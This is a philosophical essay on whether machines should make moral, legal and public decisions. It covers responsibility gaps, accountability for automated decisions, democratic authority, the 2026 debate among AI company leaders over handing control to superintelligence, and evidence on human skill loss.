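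Sparrow argues that a machine could make moral decisions of its own only if we could make sense of it feeling remorse, including the idea that guilt could ruin its life and forgiveness could transform it. We would also need to be able to tell real remorse from an imitation. We can usually do this with other people because we see their feelings in their faces and know something of their lives, but we can never be sure from a machine's output what, if anything, the machine feels. Language models make this problem worse because a model trained on human writing can produce a moving apology whether or not it feels anything.

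Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, notes that it isn't always clear whether sceptics such as Sparrow deny only that machines can be full moral agents, or also that machines can reliably do what a moral agent would do. Here we assume the machine is competent and so behaves reliably, which leaves only the question of full agency. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can convey more or less respect for people.

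Gogoshin (2023) changes Adam's story in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, time is short, and nobody else knows him as well. Asking Hal now seems sensible, and Adam remains responsible for what he does. The new story shows that a machine can be a good adviser, which helps in the case of the judge who studies a machine's proposal before signing. It doesn't show that Hal could take responsibility in Adam's place.

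Gogoshin also suggests that a machine might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being capable of remorse. If so, a machine might meet part of Susienka's requirement, because it could respond to the burglar as a person whose life matters. But Susienka also requires the decision-maker to accept responsibility. It is hard to see how a machine could do that if it could not feel sorry after learning that it had sent an innocent man to prison.

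Susienka says that even if a machine became capable of all this, there would still be a question whether we should hand our moral responsibilities to an agent that lacks the obligations human beings have to one another. This is weaker than her main argument. Judges acquire their special duties to defendants when they take the job, and it is unclear why a machine that could really understand and accept a duty couldn't acquire them in the same way. She could reply that a judge must also be a member of the community, but then she would be relying on reciprocity more than on recognition.

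Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A machine that could recognise the burglar as a person, regret its mistakes and face trial for its own crimes would meet that condition. Sparrow suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine. If it was, none of these arguments would give the burglar a reason to object to it as his judge.

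## Who can answer for a decision made by a machine?

A famous short version of the complaint that nobody answers for a machine's decision appears on a page attributed to a 1979 IBM training course. According to the page, "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision.

People quote this page more confidently than the evidence allows. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), an article for philosophers, presents it as a slide from an IBM presentation and cites a tweet. On IBM's own website, Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" without citing a source. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a tweet from February 2017. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's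 archivist searched several times and found no copy, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but there is no good evidence that it was ever IBM's policy.

The argument that computers must not make management decisions because they can't be held accountable depends on an unstated premise, that whatever makes a decision must itself be accountable for it. If it is enough that somebody is accountable, a computer may decide as long as a manager answers for the result. Managers already answer for many decisions that their staff make.

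### Four things an accountable person can provide

Suppose the benefits agency's program wrongly refuses a family, which then loses its home. When the family asks who is accountable, it may be looking for any of these:

- someone to pay for the harm
- someone who deserves the blame
- someone to give the reasons for the refusal
- someone with the power to put the decision right

The same person does not have to explain a decision, reverse it, take the blame for it and compensate anyone it harmed. An insurer can pay compensation without having done anything wrong. A clerk can explain a savings limit that he has no power to waive. An official who retired last year may deserve the blame but can no longer reverse the decision.

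Two American cases in Rubel, Castro and Pham's *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* show how much the last two matter. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because an automated background check had confused her with a Catherine Taylor in Illinois who faced a drugs charge. She found out what the mistake was but couldn't get it corrected, because the company that made the report said it couldn't alter the sources of its data. Carmen Arroyo wanted her severely disabled son to move into her flat, but a screening program reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record. He had never been convicted of anything. The program gave no details, even to the building's manager, who could have let him in. Arroyo couldn't ask for a correction because she didn't know what her son was supposed to have done.

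Human decision-makers often can't fully answer for their decisions either. In England and the United States, for example, a defendant generally can't sue a judge for damages over a bad sentence, though he can expect her to give reasons and he can appeal.

### The responsibility gap

Blame is the hardest of the four to find when a machine decides. Philosophers call the problem a *responsibility gap*, meaning that a machine causes a harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. One can set out the argument against machine decisions that rests on it like this:

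1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. Some decisions are so serious that somebody must be responsible for them.
5. People should therefore not leave those decisions to learning machines.

The claims about control come from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, and that morality and law would have to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, did conclude that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons.

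Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted the failure. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed all such errors beforehand, because a machine that learns this way has to make some.

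But people can be responsible for outcomes they don't control. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that if you choose to use a device you know is dangerous and unpredictable, you can be responsible for the harm it does. A drunk driver can't control the car when it crashes, but he could have decided not to drink. People need statistical knowledge, such as how often lifts go wrong, to decide whether a risk is worth taking, though Matthias dismisses it because it is no guarantee against a particular error.

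This reply doesn't cover every case, because the drunk driver was wrong to take the risk. Suppose the agency tested its program thoroughly and adopted it because it wrongly refuses fewer families than officials do. The agency took a reasonable risk, and nobody seems to deserve blame when the program overlooks a family's payslip, though we would have blamed an official who carelessly overlooked the same one. This gap in responsibility is real, but it arises only when everyone who built, chose and supervised the program did their job properly.

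The claim that nobody controls a learning machine is also too strong, because an agency can stop a program from learning once testing is over, or switch it off. Nyholm argues that automated cars and weapons usually act under human supervision, so we should treat what they do as a collaboration in which people are in charge. He mentions two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility. When a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said the customer was always in control. But both companies promised to improve their systems, and a company that can change how all its cars drive has a good deal of control over future crashes.

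To hold the machine itself responsible, we could dock its wages or scrap it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that we took seriously. Courts punish corporations, which don't suffer either, but Champagne and Tonkens (2013) argue in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that fining a corporation works because it hurts the people who have a stake in it. They add that reprogramming a machine may prevent future harm but leaves nobody answering for the harm already done.

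Sparrow argues that somebody must be responsible when a person dies in a war, and that the relatives are entitled to know who it is and what their reasons were. He accepts that accidents happen, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. In other settings, insisting that somebody be responsible can be perverse. If a program misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, a hospital that rejected it in order to have somebody to blame for deaths would be letting more patients die.

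The argument is based on values, since even a machine as good as the best human would make some mistakes, and there might be nobody who deserves blame for them. But the argument gets much weaker as machines improve, because there are fewer mistakes for which nobody is to blame.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose to close the responsibility gap with what they call a "blank check". A senior commander would agree beforehand, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame for anything the machines do, much as a ship's captain already accepts blame for the crew. Under their proposal, nobody should use the machines unless someone is willing to accept that blame.

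An agency could copy this arrangement. The director would have a strong reason to test the program before signing, and the family would know whom to confront. But the person who signs must be free to reject the program, or the agency could find a junior reviewer to take the blame.

It is less clear that signing makes anyone deserve blame. If I agree to serve your prison sentence, the court has somebody to lock up, but I haven't become guilty of your crime. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, but think that consent makes it fair. Consent can give the director duties, for example to apologise, pay or resign, but if she chose the program carefully, she still did nothing wrong.

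Compensation is much easier to arrange. Many legal systems already make employers pay for harm their staff cause at work, even when the employer was not at fault. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Nyholm discusses a proposal to make all users of automated cars pay a tax or contribute to an insurance scheme, since they all create the same kind of risk. He also notes the philosopher John Danaher's point that people who have suffered harm often want somebody to be punished, which an insurance payment doesn't achieve.

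Organisations that don't use learning machines also have trouble working out who is to blame. The Therac-25, the radiation machine in the Texas overdose Kuflik described, gave massive overdoses to six patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and inadequate follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Bonderud quotes a consultant who thinks that sharing accountability often leaves no one accountable.

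The comparison isn't exact, because many of the people involved with the Therac-25 could have acted better and deserved some blame, even if nobody could say how much belonged to each. With the carefully tested benefits program, there may be no one to blame. Still, the Therac-25 shows that insisting on older technology, or on a large staff, doesn't guarantee that victims will find someone to hold responsible.

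### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes be glad that nobody is responsible. He means choices where every option breaches a serious obligation. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever one she saves, she fails the other, and she may feel guilty for years.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, which means ignoring the truth. They can accept responsibility for it, and may then suffer guilt or unfair blame. Or they can pass it to someone else, who then suffers instead, as social-media moderators do when they look at horrifying material to spare the rest of us. A machine can take over such a choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks we benefit from this only if we don't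 then insist on finding a person to blame. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and wants public discussion before anyone hands over the decision.

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) extend the case to ordinary decisions, with an example much like the benefits agency. A government must choose between officials and a program that make the same number and kinds of mistakes. If an official wrongs a claimant, the claimant suffers, but being a wrongdoer is also bad for the official. The program harms just as many claimants without making anyone a wrongdoer, which is some reason to prefer it.

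Munch and colleagues use a story about a fight to argue that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. Your daughter Anna and another person are in hospital, and you learn that one of them attacked the other, who acted in self-defence. You would hope that Anna wasn't the attacker, even if nobody would ever find out, which seems right. The program also deprives officials of the chance to do good, but they answer that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more. Most people would rather make two fair hiring decisions than three fair ones and a racist one.

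This gives the government only a rather weak reason to use the program. An official who makes an honest mistake with misleading papers has done little that a parent would be ashamed of. If she refuses people out of prejudice, the main reason to replace her is what she does to them. Munch and colleagues claim only that gaps have some value, and accept that there may be better reasons to avoid them.

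The more serious objection is that organisations will exploit the idea. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when people use a technology to obscure their own responsibility and put off anyone who demands an account. Danaher replies that there is nothing to launder if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice. To guard against abuse, he would have people decide openly and in advance whether a choice is tragic. He would also compensate victims of unexpected harm from a social insurance fund.

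That safeguard needs to cover how the choice arose. A hospital may face a tragic choice between two patients because its managers bought too few ventilators. Letting a program choose spares the doctor, who did nothing wrong, but may draw attention away from the managers. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias, who first described the gap, now thinks that closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

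### Do we ask machines for better explanations than people?

People can't see how either a program or a judge reached an answer, though they often complain about this with programs. Matthias calls neural networks black boxes, but he also observes that exams and psychological tests exist because we can't look inside other people's heads.

People's accounts of their own decisions can be wrong, too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. Shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but almost all denied that its position had influenced them.

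Rejecting a program because its inner workings are obscure, while accepting a judge whose brain is just as obscure, applies a double standard. There are better reasons to hold programs to a higher standard. We know from our own experience roughly how people go wrong, and a program may repeat a hidden mistake in thousands of cases. But programs are also easier to test. An agency can rerun a claim with one fact changed, whereas a judge can't forget a burglary case and sentence the same man again as if he were of another race.

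When a language model explains why it refused a claim, it writes new text that may not describe what produced the refusal. The same is true of a judge who decides on a hunch and works out her reasons later. Her reasons are still worth having, because she commits herself to them. Suppose she writes that a burglar deserves two years because he broke into a house where a family was asleep. An appeal court can check whether anyone was at home, and a burglar who broke into an empty shop can ask for a shorter sentence. A reason she thought of afterwards can become hers if she is prepared to change the sentence when that reason turns out to be false.

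Nyholm similarly describes responsible agency as including the ability to understand criticism and to defend or change what one does. A current language model can discuss a refusal and revise it in response to an objection. But what it writes does not bind the agency using it unless the agency adopts the explanation and agrees to reverse the refusal if the explanation is wrong.

People often need only a simple explanation. Arroyo needed to know what her son was supposed to have done, and when, so that she could show it was a mistake. She didn't need the program's code. Danaher suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better for tragic choices, because it spares people from seeing the trade-offs. But the family of a patient who didn't get a ventilator could reasonably ask whether his age counted against him, and they can be entitled to an answer even if nobody deserves blame.

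### What would still need a person?

A law could ensure that victims get compensation whether or not machines improve. Such a law would answer anyone who objects to machine decisions only because nobody pays for the harm.

The law could also require organisations to correct mistakes. The company that confused the two Catherine Taylors already held the address and Social Security number that would have told them apart, so it didn't need a better machine. A second program could probably handle most appeals. People don't have to decide every case, but they need to be in charge, with the authority to step in from outside the system if both programs make the same mistake or the rule they apply is unfair.

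Better machines could give more accurate reasons for their decisions, and a law could require agencies to stand by those reasons. Together, these changes would meet most of the demand for an explanation. Some people may also want a decision-maker who personally believes the reasons, which these changes would not provide.

Only people can deserve blame for a machine's decision, unless machines become capable of something like remorse. Reducing the machine's mistakes would not change this, and neither would a law that names someone to punish, since being named doesn't make a person guilty. People who chose or supervised the machine carelessly can be blamed. If everyone who chose and supervised it did so carefully, the harm was an accident, and it would be unjust to look for a culprit.

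The IBM maxim is therefore too strong for most management decisions, which a computer can make if the company explains itself, corrects mistakes and pays for them. The maxim is more plausible for prison sentences. An official who had accepted responsibility for a sentencing program could tell a burglar sentenced to two years why the court uses it, but not why she thought he deserved that sentence, because she had never considered whether he did.

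## Do some decisions belong to particular people, however well a machine would make them?

When a machine sentences a burglar, other people may lose something too. A judge no longer decides the case, and the citizens whose laws the burglar broke no longer have a fellow citizen applying them. Some decisions may belong to particular people, much as a house belongs to its owner. An architect with better taste than yours may not move your walls without your permission, even if you would like the result. On this view, people have a claim to make some decisions themselves, whether or not a machine's decision would wrong anyone.

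### Gifts, crosswords and careers

Kuflik took his two examples, choosing a gift and solving the daily crossword, from private life, where it is easiest to accept that a decision can belong to someone. If a computer fills in the crossword, there is nothing left to value. If a program picks a scarf for your mother's birthday, she may still wear it for years, but she will wrongly take it as a sign that you thought about her. The crossword concerns only you, but she has some stake in how you chose her gift.

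Kuflik concludes that people need to use their own faculties and connect with others to live with meaning and purpose, so there is a limit to how much of their lives anyone or anything else can live for them. Tasioulas makes a related point with the example of a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply. Everyone feels wonderful, but nobody has done anything, and he thinks a good life consists largely in succeeding at worthwhile activities. He doubts that a universal basic income could make up for mass unemployment, because people also receive it passively.

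The comparison with the drug is somewhat loaded, because the drug makes people happy whatever they do, while a program that buys presents takes over one errand. A daughter who spends the hour she saves visiting her mother has probably gained more than she lost. Kuflik needs to explain which activities people should keep doing themselves, and the answer will vary, because some people love choosing presents and others dread it.

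Tasioulas's point that people develop their characters by choosing applies to bigger decisions. Suppose a woman could become a teacher or a journalist, and neither career would be better for her. Even a program that knew everything about her couldn't find the right answer, because there isn't one, and it couldn't commit her to either career. But choosing might still shape her. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when the reasons on each side don't settle a choice, a person can commit herself to one option, and that her commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it.

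However, she doesn't have to commit herself at the moment of choosing. Many devoted teachers went into teaching because their parents insisted, or because the local school had the only vacancy. A program could pick teaching for her, and she could commit to it afterwards. The argument protects her freedom to accept or reject the program's choice, but it doesn't require her to make the choice herself. It would be more worrying if she let a program pick her job, her town, her husband and her hobbies, and accepted them all equally placidly, because it would then be hard to find much of her character in any of them.

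### Is a machine worse than a friend?

If you ask your sister to choose the scarf and you sign the card, you are no more involved than if you had used the program. Kuflik accepts this, since he says that such tasks are inappropriate for anyone *or* anything other than oneself. So far, the argument applies to delegation in general, not just to machines.

Unlike a program, your sister has at least thought about your mother, so the present she chooses still reflects somebody's affection. She may also tell you to ring home more often, and she will get tired of choosing presents for you and tell you to do it yourself. A program has no such limit and costs very little, so people can hand it thousands of small choices that no friend would put up with. The main difference is therefore how much people can delegate once they are in the habit. On the other hand, a friend who advises you about your marriage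 may have interests of her own, and some people would rather put an embarrassing question to a machine.

The person who delegates these choices bears most of the loss, so she has a reason to hold back, but the law has hardly any reason to stop her. Your mother may fairly be disappointed about the scarf, but nobody thinks a regulator should hear her complaint. The limit rests on values, since it applies even if the program chooses very well, though it is closer to advice about how to live than to a ban.

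### Experts and bosses

Public decisions are different because they bind people who never agreed to delegate anything. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund examined an old argument for letting the wise rule:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
3. Those people should therefore have authority over the rest.

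Estlund was willing to grant both premises, but he rejected the conclusion. A citizen can reply to somebody who knows better, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Expertise doesn't give anyone authority without a further premise, and that is equally true if the expert is a machine. Moor had distinguished ability from power, and Estlund gives a reason to think that ability doesn't entitle anyone to power.

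American law treats expertise and authority separately. Congress gives an agency a job because of its expertise, but the agency's authority comes from Congress. As *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* explains, Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, and it has to be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. Agencies also have to let the public comment on proposed rules.

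Estlund himself rejects rule by the wise on the grounds that authority must be acceptable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. They would certainly disagree about which AI model would set the best tax rates. But stipulated competence assumes that everyone *knows* the machine decides at least as well as the best human, and if nobody could reasonably doubt that, Estlund would have much less to say against the machine's authority. He also thinks competence matters, since he holds that democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. His objection is therefore less purely about values than it sounds in the question about the boss. In practice it may still last forever, because the standards for political decisions are so fuzzy that people may never agree on how good a machine's decisions are.

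Tasioulas offers a reason that doesn't depend on disagreement. He values democratic participation partly because it produces better decisions, but also because it affirms that citizens are free and equal members of their community. Citizens would not get that affirmation if a machine wrote their laws, even if the laws were excellent.

Neither argument rules out citizens delegating a decision to a machine. If a legislature lets a program set bus fares and can take that power back next year, the legislature still has final authority. An irrevocable transfer of power is different, even if a referendum approves it, because it would bind people who were children at the time or not yet born.

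### The threat of algocracy

Danaher applied Estlund's discussion to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" for government that relies on algorithms to organise and make public decisions. In outline, he argues:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand them.
2. Governments increasingly rely on algorithms that leave people little part in a decision and that few can follow.
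3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions themselves improve.

Suppose the benefits agency is allowed to pay families in cases of "exceptional hardship", and a program learns from past cases how to weigh 300 facts about each family. A claimant who thinks a savings limit is too low can campaign to raise it. Campaigning against 300 weights is much harder, and even the minister may be unable to say what the policy is.

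Danaher considered two responses. Governments could keep such algorithms out and give up the benefits, or they could accommodate them, for example by having people review the results or by using technology to help people keep up. He doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things we value.

His worry about understanding depends on how the programs work. A language model that gave reasons for each hardship decision, and applied them consistently, would make decisions that are easier to challenge than those of a program with 300 weights. Most citizens don't understand the tax code either, though somebody usually understands any given part of it. The worry about participation would remain with a better program, but it applies more to some public decisions than to others. Citizens currently elect the people who write the rules for benefits but take no part in deciding individual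 claims. A program that checks savings against a fixed limit therefore takes away almost none of their say, while one that wrote the rules would take away a great deal of it. "Exceptional hardship" is a difficult case because the phrase is so vague that whoever applies it also partly writes the rule.

### When competence does confer authority

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave competence a larger role. He argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you will better follow the reasons that already apply to you by obeying their directives than by deciding for yourself. For example, you already have a reason not to poison yourself. If the drug regulator knows more than you do about safe doses, obeying it makes you less likely to poison yourself, so it has authority over you on that subject.

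Raz was writing about people and institutions, but a machine that knew more than the regulator would seem to qualify on the same grounds. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, quotes the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who similarly thinks we are content to let machines decide as long as they make the decisions we would make if we were smart enough and had enough data and time.

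Raz's theory would, however, limit a machine's authority in two ways. First, authority on his account varies from person to person. The drug regulator may have none over a pharmacologist who knows more about a drug than it does, and a machine would have authority only over the people it could help, on the subjects where it could help them. Second, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for yourself, a condition Raz discussed at length in a 2006 article. Drug doses easily meet this condition, but marriage probably doesn't, because a woman may be better off choosing a husband herself, even somewhat badly, than marrying the man a program would have picked.

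This condition leaves room for arguments from both competence and values. Competence can confer authority, except on matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. The condition doesn't specify which matters these are, and people will disagree, especially about politics. Raz himself thought the point of democratic participation was to promote sound decisions. Someone else could say that it is better for a nation to write its own criminal law than to have the best criminal law, a view fairly close to Tasioulas's. Letting a machine decide which matters qualify would be risky for the same reason that Moor didn't want computers to rank our basic values.

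Stephen Darwall objects that Joseph Raz's account makes authority too easy to acquire. You might save far more for retirement if you did whatever a financial expert told you, but she still has no right to order you to save, and you don't wrong her if you spend the money instead. This seems correct, and it applies to machines too. A machine's competence can give you an excellent reason to do what it recommends, but forcing you to do it requires a further justification, such as protecting other people or carrying out a law your fellow citizens made.

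### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued about these questions in public. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, described a view common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees think that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person. As Mills reports it, this view is based on competence. Once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, the argument goes, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, just as it would be wrong to insist on human drivers once self-driving cars are safer.

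Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want AI to take over decisions that lives and safety depend on. But he had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought the Axios report blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Axios stood by its report.

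Amodei opposes government by AI on grounds of legitimacy. In his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, he writes that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". This limit rests on values, because he assumes for the sake of argument that the AI would govern competently.

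He gives several grounds for limiting the tasks AI does. He thinks that AI which builds the next generation of AI without proper supervision might improve faster than people can control, and that people may be unable to trust safety research done by AI. Both worries are about reliability. He would also consider slowing some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. That reason is moral rather than about competence, and a better machine might make it more pressing. Finally, he expects people to keep some activities for themselves even when AI is better at them, which is the point of Kuflik's crossword.

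The distinction between governing and completing a task is helpful for cars and cancer drugs, but a sentencing program does both, since it completes a task from beginning to end and uses state power to lock someone up. Mills mentions another awkward case. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps by standards derived from human values. Few political decisions matter more than who gets what, even if this one might look like a large payroll calculation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected an idea of this kind in early November, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

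On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, saying they would rather do without superintelligence than build it at the cost of people's control over their own future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and said that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. Their refusal to trade human control for superintelligence sounds values-based. So does an earlier remark by Altman, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He said it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their future agency and control.

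Altman and Brockman's reasons for the limits, though, are largely about safety. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the aims people intended, may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. The limits can change as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow. Relaxing them in this way makes sense if control is insurance against AI going wrong, but if the future belongs to people by right, no amount of confidence would justify taking it from them. It might still justify building a more capable system that people could overrule. Altman and Brockman seem to hold both views, and they don't have to choose between them as long as nobody can build a superintelligence that is certain to stay aligned.

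Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a different reason in a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Salient's critical account, *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, reports that he based humanity's claim to remain in charge on people having built society and civilisation. This is a values-based reason, but not a very strong one by itself. A founder's great-grandchildren didn't build the company, and they don't have a right to run it for ever.

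Ball's practical worry is more serious. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, so that human managers only slow it down. Competition gives the owners a powerful incentive to let the systems run the company. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose control of it without anyone having decided that they should. Amodei's distinction would not prevent this, because each company would only be handing over tasks.

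The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only better alternative thezvi knows of is not building superintelligence. If thezvi is right, the executives' broad agreement that people should remain in charge does little to ensure that they will, because people can keep the right to decide while losing any real ability to use it.

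### Oversight and lost skill

Kuflik's duty of background oversight, which is to review a computer's work periodically and revoke its authority if necessary, is meant to preserve that ability. He warns that people magnify their own fallibility if they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience and insight behind the programs. Somebody at the benefits agency has to know what a good hardship decision looks like in order to check the program's decisions, and there may be nobody left who does if no official has made one for ten years.

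The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that began using an AI tool to spot growths in late 2021, in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

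Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for the tool to point things out. But the study was observational, compared different patients at different times, and had no comparison group of centres without AI. The centres also carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, nearly twice as many as before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the tool, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since these tools have generally increased detection in randomised trials, something else had probably changed too, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI made these doctors worse, though it is a good reason to run a better study.

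A 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues shows more about which skills fade. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off various kinds of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. This is a problem for Kuflik, because overseeing a machine depends much more on that kind of thinking than on handling the controls.

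People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without a chatbot, but 17 per cent worse on an exam taken unaided. Another group used a version that, instead of answers, gave hints written with teachers' help. They did far better in practice than the students without a chatbot and about as well in the exam, so the harm seems to depend a good deal on the tool's design. Because the students were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study.

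### A moral argument or a long-run competence argument?

The argument from lost skill is mostly about competence over a longer period. A hospital that adopts a good program gets better results now, but may get worse ones later if the program fails and the doctors can't notice or take over. Someone can make this argument while accepting that the machine decides well today, but not while assuming that it will always decide well and be available. Lacking a skill doesn't always bother us in itself, since most of us can't navigate by the stars and don't feel diminished by it.

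Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, asks what would remain for people to do if AI performed every task perfectly once they had set the goals, but had no authority over those goals. Yao argues that people would still have to set and revise the goals, give and test reasons, challenge decisions, and be able to refuse or redesign a system. They would also need to take part in the activities through which they learn judgment. Yao calls the loss of these capacities *capacity dissolution* and distinguishes it from ordinary loss of skill. A doctor can stop calculating risk scores by hand without losing anything important. It is worse if nobody at the hospital can explain why the score should count, or what a patient should do if it is wrong for her.

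Not everyone has to know everything, and Yao suggests that specialists, officials and the public could share these capacities. But each time people successfully delegate a task, they can lose another chance to practise those capacities, and the loss is easy to miss because the essays and reports keep getting better. The argument is conceptual, and Yao doesn't measure whether this is happening.

Yao's conclusion partly follows from the assumption that AI takes its goals from people, since people then need to be good at setting goals. Yao also gives a reason to think they might get worse at it. Legislators who have never met a claimant, advised by officials who have never decided a claim, could order a flawless program to apply a foolish definition of hardship. Assuming that the machine is competent doesn't prevent this, because the legislators are the incompetent ones. Still, the harm is that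 families get bad decisions, so this is also a long-run competence argument, though about the competence of people.

Susienka comes closer to a purely moral argument. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* she claims that handing grave decisions to machines degrades the people who hand them over, as well as those whom the decisions are about. She says it undermines the agency and dignity that come from taking "effective responsibility" for oneself and one's society. This is partly the worry about skill again, since she thinks people's capacities shrink. But people who never exercise responsibility could lack this dignity even if their skills were intact.

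The claim that some decisions belong to particular people is weak when made on behalf of judges, because giving a judge a more dignified career doesn't justify giving a burglar a worse sentence. The claim is stronger on behalf of citizens. A people that never has to decide whom to punish, or how severely, has given up part of running its own society, even if it never needs that part back.

Pilots practise in simulators, and judges could do the same. A court that used a sentencing program could require its judges to sentence imaginary burglars every month and compare their decisions. This would prevent much of the loss of skill, and no real defendant would get a worse sentence to train a judge. It would do nothing for effective responsibility, because the practice sentences would not be carried out. To keep that responsibility, citizens or their representatives would have to go on making some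 grave decisions that take effect. They could do this by sentencing individual burglars, or by writing the rules that the program has to follow.

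## Do people object to how well machines decide or to machines deciding at all?

Researchers have told members of the public how well a machine performs and asked whether they would let it decide. People who refuse even when told that the machine performs well may object to machines deciding at all, but they may also doubt what the researchers told them.

### Early experiments on moral decisions

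*People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reported nine studies of decisions about life, death and liberty. In the first, about 240 people from the United States and Canada read about a new car in which either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions. They rated how acceptable this was from 1 (least) to 5 (most), and the driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. Participants weren't told which drove better, so the program's lower rating could reflect either an expectation that it would crash more often or a belief that only people should make such decisions.

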